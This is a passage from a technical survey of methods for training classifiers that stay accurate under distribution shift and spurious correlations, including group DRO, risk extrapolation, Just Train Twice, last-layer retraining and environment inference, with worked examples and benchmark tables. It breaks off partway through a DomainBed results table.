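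| Label | Colour | Digit | Prediction | Loss | Weight of the group | New u | New v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −0.700 | 1.445 | 0.250 → 0.407 | 0.346 | 0.354 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.700 | 0.045 | 0.198 → 0.201 | 0.376 | 0.384 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.008 | 0.508 | 0.197 → 0.240 | 0.497 | 0.263 |

The colour is wrong in the first row, so the loss is high. The group's weight jumps, and the gradient step moves weight from the colour to the digit. In the second row the colour is right and little changes. (The digit happens to be right in all three rows. It is wrong in a quarter of examples, and those steps reduce u.)

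An earlier algorithm switched at every step to the group with the worst average loss, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their algorithm changes the group weights gradually and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. For convex losses, they prove an upper bound on the gap between the worst-group risk of the averaged parameters and the best possible value. The bound shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, so halving it takes four times as many updates.

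That guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) treats group DRO as one example of a much wider class of nonconvex problems. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) analyses a single-neuron network, which suggests how hard detailed guarantees are to obtain.

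### Why memorisation cancels the benefit

Large networks can fit every training example, and then the average and worst-group objectives no longer differ. Losses cannot be negative, so if the average training loss is zero, the loss is also zero on every example and in every group. ERM has then minimised the worst-group training loss too. The model may still be wrong about most new examples from a small group, because it has only memorised that group's training examples.

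Sagawa and colleagues studied this on three datasets:

- **Waterbirds** consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.
- **CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men appear in 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures.
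- **MultiNLI** consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions. Of 206,175 training pairs, 1,521 have a negation in a second sentence that follows from the first.

They fine-tuned image networks on the first two and the language model BERT on the third, with these test accuracies:

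| Training | Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
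| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

When trained to convergence, both methods reached a worst-group training accuracy of at least 99%. Group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was no higher than the other method's on CelebA, less than one point higher on MultiNLI and 17 points higher on Waterbirds. Despite the Waterbirds result, Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly.

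The strong weight penalty multiplies the sum of the squared weights by 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, instead of the usual 0.0001. The network can then no longer fit every training example, so the objective determines which errors it makes. On Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples, while group DRO correctly classified 97.5%. Stopping training early had a similar effect, and it also worked on MultiNLI, where a stronger weight penalty did not. With ERM, regularisation greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on both image datasets.

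### Small groups

Even with strong regularisation, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss before comparing the groups, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. The best value on Waterbirds was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group (56 examples) and 0.03 to that of the largest (3,498). The smallest group is then treated as worse than the largest until its training loss is 0.23 lower. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, while average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 2.9 points.

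Later theory confirms that the smallest group is the limiting factor. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) bounds how much replacing one training example can change group DRO's solution, and the bound depends on the size of the smallest group rather than the size of the dataset. One picture can shift the average loss of a group of 56 by up to 1/56 of the range of the loss, about 86 times as much as it can shift the average over all 4,795 pictures. For a related method, *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) proves that the error in the estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the dimension and n the sample size. This is a faster rate than the previous bound for that method gave.

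A small sample may also misrepresent its group. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, address this by letting each group's distribution vary within a set distance of its training data. Before updating the weights, their algorithm shifts each training example to increase its loss minus a penalty for the distance moved. It then updates the weights using the losses on the shifted examples. This protects against some changes within a group, which plain group DRO ignores, but requires several extra gradient computations per example.

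Private training makes it harder to do well on small groups. Differentially private training caps each example's gradient to help hide whether a particular person's data was in the training set. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) point out that this cap can undo the group weights. If the four Waterbirds groups had equal weight and examples were drawn from the pooled data, the gradient of each waterbird on land would need to be multiplied by about 21, and the cap could remove most of that increase. Their method draws more examples from groups with high weights and lowers the cap for groups from which it draws a larger share. They report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss of average accuracy.

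### The choice of groups decides the outcome

If the groups in the two-bit example are the two training environments, (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), the group DRO solution is the best predictor for the second environment, where the colour is less reliable. This predictor outputs 0.846X₂ when digit and colour agree and 0.143X₂ when they differ. Its risk is 0.264 in the second environment and 0.182 in the first. No predictor has a lower risk in the second environment, so none can have a lower worst-group risk.

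Now suppose the groups are the four combinations of label and colour. ERM's risk is 0.065 in the two groups where the colour is right and 1.087 in the two where it is wrong. If all four groups have equal weight, the colour is right half the time and carries no information about the label. The best predictor is then half the digit, which has a risk of 0.375 in every group. Any other predictor has a higher average risk over the four groups, so its risk must exceed 0.375 in at least one of them. Half the digit is therefore the group DRO solution.

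| Method | Risk at (0.25, 0.1) | Risk at (0.25, 0.2) | Risk at test (0.25, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Group DRO, environments as groups | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.834 |
| Group DRO, label and colour as groups | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The last two rows use the same data and algorithm but group the data differently. Mixtures of the two environments only cover colour error rates between 0.1 and 0.2, whereas mixtures of the four label–colour groups cover every rate from 0 to 1, including the test rate of 0.9. But to form those four groups, the trainer has to know that colour is the unreliable feature, which IRM does not require.

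Neural networks behave the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) reports a test accuracy of 22.3% for group DRO on Colored MNIST with the environments as groups, close to ERM's 17.1%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% for group DRO on a coloured version of MNIST, where the method had labels for the colour groups. The two-bit calculation predicts this contrast, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

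Arjovsky and colleagues gave a general reason why worst-case training fails when the groups are environments. Under mild conditions, the solution of the worst-case problem is also a stationary point of a weighted sum of the environments' risks, Σ λₑRₑ(f), for some non-negative weights λₑ. In the two-bit example, the weights are 0 and 1 when the groups are the two environments, and a quarter each when they are the four label–colour groups. Ordinary training on a suitable mixture of the environments could therefore reach the same solution. If colour is useful in every such mixture, the worst-case solution uses it.

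The three-variable regression from the discussion of IRM shows this. In that example, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Group DRO selects the best predictor for the noisier environment, 0.048X₁ + 0.952X₂, which puts slightly more weight on the effect X₂ than ERM does. Some versions of robust training subtract a baseline from each environment's risk so that a noisy environment does not dominate. With the variance of Y as the baseline, the solution is 0.091X₁ + 0.909X₂, the best predictor for the less noisy environment. Other baselines give predictors between these two, so none of them yields the invariant predictor X₁.

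But fixed weights cannot always replace group DRO. For convex problems, Sagawa and colleagues prove that there are weights for which the robust solution minimises the weighted loss, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity there may be no such weights, because the robust solution can be a stationary point of the weighted loss without minimising it. In their counterexample with two data points, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average gives 1.0.

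### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues proposed risk extrapolation (REx) to get beyond mixtures of the training environments. Its usual form, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the environments' risks:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f)).

At λ = 0 this is ordinary training on environments of equal size. As λ grows, training puts more weight on making the risks equal, even if this raises the risk in the easier environments.

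The two-bit example shows why this can help. For a fixed predictor, the risk is a linear function of the colour's error rate β. The ERM predictor's risk rises by 0.102 as β goes from 0.1 to 0.2, and seven more steps of the same size bring β to the test rate of 0.9 and the risk to 0.985. A small difference between the training environments thus gives the slope of a line that extends to the test environment. V-REx flattens this line. Among predictors with equal risks in both training environments, the one with the lowest risk outputs half the digit's value.

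Group DRO uses non-negative weights on the two environments, which can only give an average β between 0.1 and 0.2. Half the digit is the best predictor at β = 0.5, which weights of 4 and −3 give, since 4 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. A version of risk extrapolation called minimax REx allows such weights. It minimises the highest weighted sum of risks, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative down to a set limit. In this example it selects half the digit for any limit of −3 or lower. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler and more stable, but like IRMv1 it needs a large λ. Half the digit has a lower V-REx objective than the ERM predictor only if λ exceeds about 120.

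On Colored MNIST, with settings tuned on the test environment, V-REx had a test accuracy of 68.7%, minimax REx 66.1% and IRM 66.9%. Krueger and colleagues then made the inputs differ between the environments as well, for instance by making some digits more common in one than in the other. V-REx did better than IRM on all three variants. With a strong imbalance, IRM beat chance in none of the 340 settings tried in a random search, and V-REx did so in only 2% to 24% of them, depending on the variant.

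Requiring equal risks is also a useful addition to IRM. When the digit is wrong only 10% of the time, a predictor that uses colour can satisfy IRMv1's condition because two errors cancel in the gradient. But that predictor's risks in the two training environments are 0.15 and 0.17, so V-REx penalises it. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) proves that in two-bit problems of this kind, the predictors that satisfy IRMv1's condition and have equal risks are exactly the invariant ones, whatever the digit's error rate.

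The weakness of V-REx is that risks can differ for reasons unrelated to spurious features. If some environments have noisier labels, even a perfect predictor has a higher risk there. In the three-variable regression, the squared error of predicting Y from its cause X₁ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. For a general linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂ it is

σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b².

This is the same for both values of σ² only if a = 0 and b = 1. A strict V-REx penalty therefore produces a model that uses only X₂, the effect of Y, and gives no weight to the cause. Subtracting the noise variance from each environment's risk would correct this, but the trainer rarely knows that variance. Krueger and colleagues ran such regressions and confirmed that V-REx does poorly when the noise in Y varies, whereas IRM still performs adequately. Their proof that equal risks identify the causes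 of Y assumes that the noise is the same in every environment.

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, slightly changed the penalty to justify it theoretically and derived a scheme for choosing its weight. They too found that the penalty recovers an invariant predictor only under certain conditions.

### Balancing the groups

With label–colour groups in the two-bit example, group DRO ends up weighting the groups equally, so sampling equally from each group would have given the same predictor without adjusting any weights. Sagawa and colleagues tested this baseline, tuning regularisation for each method. Equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, not far below group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

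Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, made a more thorough comparison. They gave every method 50 random settings on each dataset and ran each setting five times. They also included CivilComments, a set of online comments in which toxicity is correlated with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. Worst-group accuracies were:

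| Method | Uses groups in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Balanced sampling of classes | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Balanced sampling of groups | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Cutting all groups to the smallest | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
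| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Among the methods that use groups, the differences were statistically significant only on MultiNLI, where group DRO was clearly better. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds pictures, yet it gave the highest accuracy on that dataset. Presumably so few pictures were enough because the networks had already learned to recognise objects from a far larger dataset. Cutting the groups was also about seven times faster than group DRO.

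ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 47.8% in the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues and 79.7% in the one by Idrissi and colleagues, who searched over more settings. Both teams kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues selected by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Careful selection of an ordinary ERM model may therefore provide much of the advantage usually credited to robust training.

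### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for its training data. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a new network on data in which those examples appear several times. The idea is that a network stopped early will have learned the spurious feature, so most of its errors will be examples where that feature misleads. They choose the number of repetitions by worst-group accuracy on validation data; Idrissi and colleagues, in their comparison, tried values from 4 to 100.

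On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, a group that made up 19.1% of the errors but only 1.2% of the training data. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across four datasets, it closed three-quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Replacing each repeated example with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so JTT seems to work as an approximate form of group balancing.

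Some of the effect comes from balancing the classes. Waterbirds on water, where the background is a reliable cue, were also over-represented among the errors, because waterbirds are less common than landbirds. Leaving them out of the repeated examples lowered accuracy by 6 points. This fits the results of Idrissi and colleagues, who found that sampling the classes equally did about as well as JTT or better on all four datasets.

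JTT still needs group labels for validation. When its settings were chosen by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than that of ERM tuned for the worst group. But a small labelled set can be enough. With 119 validation pictures, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.9%.

### Retraining the last layer

All the methods above change how the whole network is trained. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) examined whether this is necessary in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. When they trained a network on Waterbirds by ERM and replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background reached 94%, up from 38.4%. The representation Φ had evidently learned to recognise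 the birds, but the head w gave too much weight to the background.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the representation Φ learned by ERM, discards the head and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments, compared with 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% for group DRO. DFR needs group labels only for the held-out set, and fitting the head takes minutes once the features are computed.

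Retraining the head also helped somewhat when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data, for less obvious reasons. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that features of training examples collapse towards their class average, while features of held-out examples do not. They found no such collapse within the usual length of training. Retraining improved greatly on ERM when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, but not when the balance was the same. They also found that two variants without group labels balance the groups implicitly, one by balancing the classes and the other by giving more weight to examples that the ERM model gets wrong.

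A new head can only use features that Φ has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a simple digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, they could not recover the photograph's class accurately from the features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

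Recent comparisons do not settle which approach is better. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO generally corrected models more strongly than DFR but took longer to converge. On one artificial dataset, the original model missed nearly all of the minority examples. Group DRO got about half of them right but lost some accuracy on the majority. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) applied robust methods only to the last layer, on frozen features from four networks. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA ranged from 20% to 84% for ERM, and the robust methods averaged between 63% and 95%. These figures exclude 33 of 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy fell below a set floor.

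## What each method requires of data and architecture

Nearly all the experiments above used classifiers that assign one label to each input, on datasets with known environments or groups. Some of the methods are hard to apply in other settings. The table orders the methods by how much they intervene in the model, from most to least, and ends with ordinary training, which needs only a loss for each example.

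| Method | Extra labels on training data | Environments per training step | What it uses from the model | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | Environment | Usually two or more | A feature vector from a chosen layer | A second network, trained against the first |
| CORAL | Environment | At least two | A feature vector from a chosen layer | Covariance matrices |
| IRMv1 | Environment | One is enough | The outputs and the loss | A derivative inside the objective |
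| V-REx | Environment | At least two | The loss per example | The variance of the average losses |
| Group DRO | Group | One is enough | The loss per example | One weight per group |
| ERM | None | Any | The loss per example | Nothing |

In domain adaptation, the environment label for DANN and CORAL only has to say whether an example comes from the source or the target.

### Labels, unlabelled data and batches

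Environment labels often require no extra annotation, because a camera or hospital usually records where a picture came from. Group labels can require a lot of it. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) reports that at least ten crowdworkers assessed each comment in CivilComments, marking whether it was toxic and which demographic identities it mentioned. Labels that need no annotation may still divide the data unhelpfully, as the two training environments do for group DRO in the two-bit example. Lopez-Paz calls the lack of a "golden recipe" for choosing environments a central obstacle to generalising beyond the training distribution.

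DANN and CORAL are the only methods in the table that can use unlabelled examples. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues added 14.5 million of them to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. For camera traps, they found 819,120 unlabelled pictures from 3,215 additional cameras, but none from the target cameras. Code completion has no unlabelled data, since the next piece of code is the label. They did not run DANN or CORAL on CivilComments because the labelled and unlabelled comments came from the same distribution, so there was nothing to align.

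The number of environments a training step must include depends on the objective. IRMv1's objective is a sum with one term per environment, so a step can use examples from a single environment. Group DRO can update on a single example. V-REx and CORAL compare environments with each other, so every step needs data from at least two. This is difficult when environments are numerous and small. In one WILDS dataset for predicting the biological activity of molecules, each environment is a scaffold, a group of molecules with a similar structure. The training data has 44,930 scaffolds with an average of about eight labelled molecules each, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix per scaffold. For this and the other datasets on which they ran CORAL, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues used a simpler version that compares one labelled batch with one unlabelled batch, without dividing either batch further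 by environment.

### Choosing a layer

DANN and CORAL need a feature vector of the same length for every example. The trainer must choose which layer provides it, and everything above that layer counts as the classifier.

If the penalty is applied at too early a layer, the network above it is large and flexible, so the divergence D in the Ben-David bound is hard to reduce, and DANN needs an equally flexible domain classifier. Early features also mostly describe edges and textures and don't yet separate the labels, so the penalty can easily match cows in one environment with camels in another. Early layers also tend to be very wide. The first layer of ResNet-50, a common image network, outputs 64 maps of 112 × 112 numbers, or about 800,000 features per picture, compared with 2,048 just below the head.

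If the aligned layer is too late in the network, earlier layers may already have discarded information that would have kept the joint error J low. In the two-bit example, if only the colour is left, the penalty is already zero, so its gradient does not help recover the digit. Practitioners usually align the layer just below the head, but this is a convention, not a result of the theory.

The accuracy of CORAL's covariance estimates depends on the batch size. With 512 features, a covariance matrix has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 distinct entries. A batch with 32 examples per environment supplies only 32 × 512 = 16,384 numbers to estimate them. After subtracting the mean, 32 examples can vary in at most 31 directions, so the estimated matrix has zero variance in at least 481 others.

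Suppose CORAL compares 32 examples from each of two environments, and the 512 features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 in both. The true penalty is zero, but the squared distance between the two estimated covariance matrices averages 2 × 512 × 513 / 31, or about 16,900. The squared entries of the true matrix add up to only 512, and reducing the noise to that level takes about 1,000 examples per environment. Smaller features also reduce the noise, so the penalty pushes the network towards them even when the true covariances are the same.

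DANN is less sensitive to batch size because its domain classifier learns over many batches, but that classifier is a second network to tune. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues used separate learning rates for the representation, the head and the domain classifier, whereas Ganin and colleagues used one for all three.

### Object detection

Some tasks have no obvious feature vector to align. One WILDS dataset consists of overhead photographs of wheat fields, and the model has to draw a box around every wheat head. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues left out both CORAL and DANN for this dataset because neither method extends easily to object detection.

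A typical detector computes a grid of features for the whole picture, proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. A trainer could align the grid features, but they describe soil and sky as well as wheat. Aligning the region features raises the problem of unequal class proportions. If wheat makes up a much larger share of the regions in one place than in another, matching the distributions would match some wheat with background. Pictures from one Swiss session average 66 wheat heads, while those from one Australian session average between two and three.

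IRMv1 is also awkward to apply to object detection, because its penalty depends on how the loss changes when the model's output is scaled. Multiplying a class score by 1.1 makes the model more confident, but multiplying a box's coordinates by 1.1 moves the box. The wheat experiments in the original version of the benchmark included group DRO but not CORAL or IRM.

### Methods that use only outputs or losses

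For ordinary classifiers, IRMv1 is much easier to add than feature alignment. It needs no choice of layer and no second network, because its head is a fixed multiplier of 1 on the outputs. Its penalty contains a derivative, so gradient descent has to differentiate twice. Because the multiplier comes after the network, this requires second derivatives of the loss function but only first derivatives of the network, which takes less computation than differentiating the network twice. For the loss ½(f − Y)², for example, the derivative in the penalty is the average of f(f − Y), which depends on the network only through its output f.

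V-REx does not need second derivatives at all. For m environments with average risk R̄, the gradient of its objective is

Σₑ [1 + (2λ/m)(Rₑ − R̄)] ∇Rₑ.

This is the gradient of ordinary training with a different weight on each environment. At the ERM predictor in the two-bit example, the risks are 0.167 and 0.269, so with λ = 120 the weights are −5.1 and 7.1. Because the first weight is negative, the step raises the loss in the easier environment. Group DRO also reweights losses, but its weights are never negative.

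Group DRO and V-REx work with any architecture trained by gradient descent, because averaging or reweighting losses requires no knowledge of how the model computed them. The model's output can be a label, a set of boxes or, as with transformers that generate text, a sequence of words. But a loss contains little information about why an environment is difficult, so noisy labels can mislead V-REx.

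### Inferring the environments

All the methods except ERM need environment or group labels. Two well-known attempts to infer these labels start from the mistakes of a model that relies on a spurious feature, much as Just Train Twice does.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method known as EIIL:

1. Train a reference model by ERM.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Keeping the reference model fixed, adjust these probabilities to make its IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
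3. Train a new model on the inferred environments, using IRM or group DRO.

Suppose the reference model in the two-bit example uses only the colour. Creager and colleagues prove that the split that most violates invariance then puts the examples where colour and label agree in one environment and the rest in the other. The best multiplier for the colour is now 1 in the first environment and −1 in the second, a much larger contrast than the 0.8 and 0.6 of the original environments. The digit still matches the label 75% of the time in both. Inferred environments can therefore be better than the given ones, as they were for IRM on Colored MNIST. If the reference model uses a mixture of stable and spurious features, the split no longer has this guarantee, although it still helped on Waterbirds.

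A reference network that trains for too long memorises the exceptions and stops making informative mistakes. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this affects earlier methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79% when the reference network stopped training at exactly the right time and 68% without early stopping. Finding the right time requires validation data with human group labels, the same labels the method was supposed to replace.

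Their own method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), avoids this by having two networks check each other:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one network on each.
2. During training, let each network predict the labels of the half it does not train on. Replace a label with this prediction at random, more often when the prediction is confident. With two classes and a predicted probability p, the chance is 2p − 1, so it is 80% for p = 0.9.
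3. At the end, put every example whose original label either network gets wrong in one environment, and all the others in the second.

The second step makes the networks rely more on the spurious feature, because once some of the cows on sand have the label "camel", the background predicts the labels better than before. The trainer chooses the settings that change the most labels, which requires no group labels.

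Group DRO with environments inferred by XRM averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, compared with 80.5% with human group labels and about 68% with class labels alone. On the XRM paper's version of Colored MNIST, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 69.7% with the inferred environments and 10.1% with the original ones.

The inferred labels do not always work as well as human ones. When Pezeshki and colleagues cut all the groups in CivilComments to the size of the smallest, worst-group accuracy was 44.6% with the groups XRM inferred and 71.1% with the human-labelled ones. On four image datasets, CORAL's average accuracy with inferred environments was within about one point of its accuracy with the real ones, but on a fifth, DomainNet, it was six points lower.

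### Why inference needs an assumption

No method can infer the right environments from inputs and labels alone in every case. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with an example that is identical to the two-bit problem once the training environments are pooled. The digit is then wrong 25% of the time and the colour 15%. There are at least two ways to produce such data:

- The digit is wrong 25% of the time in both environments, and the colour 10% in one and 20% in the other.
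- The colour is wrong 15% of the time in both environments, and the digit 20% in one and 30% in the other.

The stable feature is the digit in the first case and the colour in the second. But every combination of digit, colour and label has the same probability in both cases, so an algorithm that receives only the pooled data must treat them identically and will be wrong about at least one. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any such distribution with a spurious feature, a different process generates the same data with a different set of invariant features.

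They then tested both cases with images, making the unstable feature wrong 90% of the time at test:

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, digit stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does well in the first case and fails in the second because its reference model relies on colour in both, so the inferred split always makes colour look unstable. XRM has the same bias. In a similar pair of tests, Pezeshki and colleagues report 71% for XRM with group DRO and 37% for ERM when the digit was stable, but 57% and 85% respectively when the colour was stable. Both methods therefore assume that whatever a network learns most easily is spurious. That is often reasonable for backgrounds in photographs, but the training data cannot confirm it.

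Lin and colleagues suggest using additional information that often comes with the data, such as the time or place of each observation. Their method trains a function to assign examples to environments using only this information. The function is trained to maximise how much separate heads for each environment would improve on a shared head, while the model learns features that keep this improvement small. They prove that the method finds the invariant features when the additional information meets certain conditions. Time and place cannot help if they are unrelated to how the spurious feature varies.

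### How many environments are enough?

The number of training environments IRM needs depends on the number of features, as in the threshold by Rosenfeld and colleagues, where the environments must outnumber the spurious features. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) give a more general answer for classification in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* They assume that the training environments are a random sample from some family of environments, and that at least one classifier in the class being considered does reasonably well on all of them. The aim is an error rate of at most τ on almost every new environment from the same family. This is stricter than a low average error, since a classifier with an average error of 25% could make no errors in three-quarters of the environments and misclassify everything in the rest.

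The number of environments needed depends on the domain shattering dimension. A class of classifiers shatters a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set into two parts, some classifier has an error below τ − α in every environment in one part and above τ in every environment in the other, where τ is an error threshold and α is a margin. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. If it is large, a classifier can have low error on many training environments and still have high error on others.

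For the two-bit example with τ = 0.3 and α = 0.04, the dimension is 2. In the two environments where the colour is wrong 10% and 90% of the time, four rules produce every combination of low and high error. Following the digit gives a low error in both environments, following the opposite of the digit gives a high error in both, following the colour gives a low error only in the first, and following the opposite of the colour gives a low error only in the second. No set of three environments allows every combination, because the error rate of any rule is a linear function of the colour's error rate β. A rule with a low error at two values of β therefore also has a low error at every value between them.

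Dwork and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the required number of environments that match up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound comes from choosing the classifier with the lowest worst-case error on the sampled environments, which is group DRO's objective with environments as groups. They also show that the domain shattering dimension is at most of the order of d log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that the class can label in every possible way. The domain shattering dimension can be much smaller than this bound, and it is 1 if all the environments are sufficiently similar.

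Random sampling is essential here. If β is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 in the two-bit example, predicting from the digit gives the lowest worst-case error unless the sampled values are all below 0.25 or all above 0.75. With three environments, the chance of such a sample is 2 × 0.25³, or about 3%. The original values, 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test, are not a plausible sample from one family.

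In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (September 2026), Zheng proposes that the number of examples required per environment has the form A/E + B, where E is the number of environments. More environments would then reduce the number needed from each, but never below B.

The proof, though, wrongly assumes that a single classifier trained on the pooled data has a training loss no higher than the average loss of classifiers fitted to each environment separately. Its loss is in fact at least as high, because each separate classifier has the lowest possible training loss in its own environment. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped in half the environments, a single classifier is wrong half the time on average however much data there is, but the bound shrinks to zero as the data grows. If all environments share a best classifier, the bound holds trivially, because ordinary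 training produces a classifier whose training loss is no higher than that of the shared one.

*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) studies training with an added penalty on the complexity of the classifier, and concludes that the penalty should be larger when data is scarce. Its bounds depend on β, which here is the most that the average training loss can change when the examples from one environment are replaced with others. The bounds are too strong, because the proof rescales the gap between true and training loss without rescaling β. With 10 environments of 100 examples each and a loss of 0 or 1, β is 0.1, and the bounds imply that the gap exceeds 0.004 at most 5% of the time. If the labels are coin flips, the gap exceeds 0.004 about 40% of the time. The bounds also include a term for the distance between the training and target environments,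 which a trainer cannot measure or reduce without target data.

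## How the methods compare with ordinary training

Papers that propose a method for domain generalisation have often compared it with scores copied from earlier papers, which used different networks, data augmentation and tuning. Any of these differences can produce a gain. Two benchmarks, DomainBed and WILDS, compared the best-known methods with ERM under equal conditions, and on most datasets none of the methods clearly beat ERM.

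### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2021 version of DomainBed has seven image datasets and fourteen algorithms. Two of the datasets are built from MNIST digits: Colored MNIST and a version with the digits rotated by six angles. PACS has photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and OfficeHome and DomainNet also mix styles. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita uses camera-trap pictures.

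Each environment serves in turn as the test environment for models trained on the others. For every algorithm and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. They repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in total. Except on the digit datasets, every network started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

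The results depend on the rule for choosing one of the 20 models. The columns below give average accuracy over the seven datasets when the choice relies on held-out data from the training environments, on leaving out each training environment in turn, or on labelled data from the test environment:

| Method | Training environments | Leave one out | Test environment |
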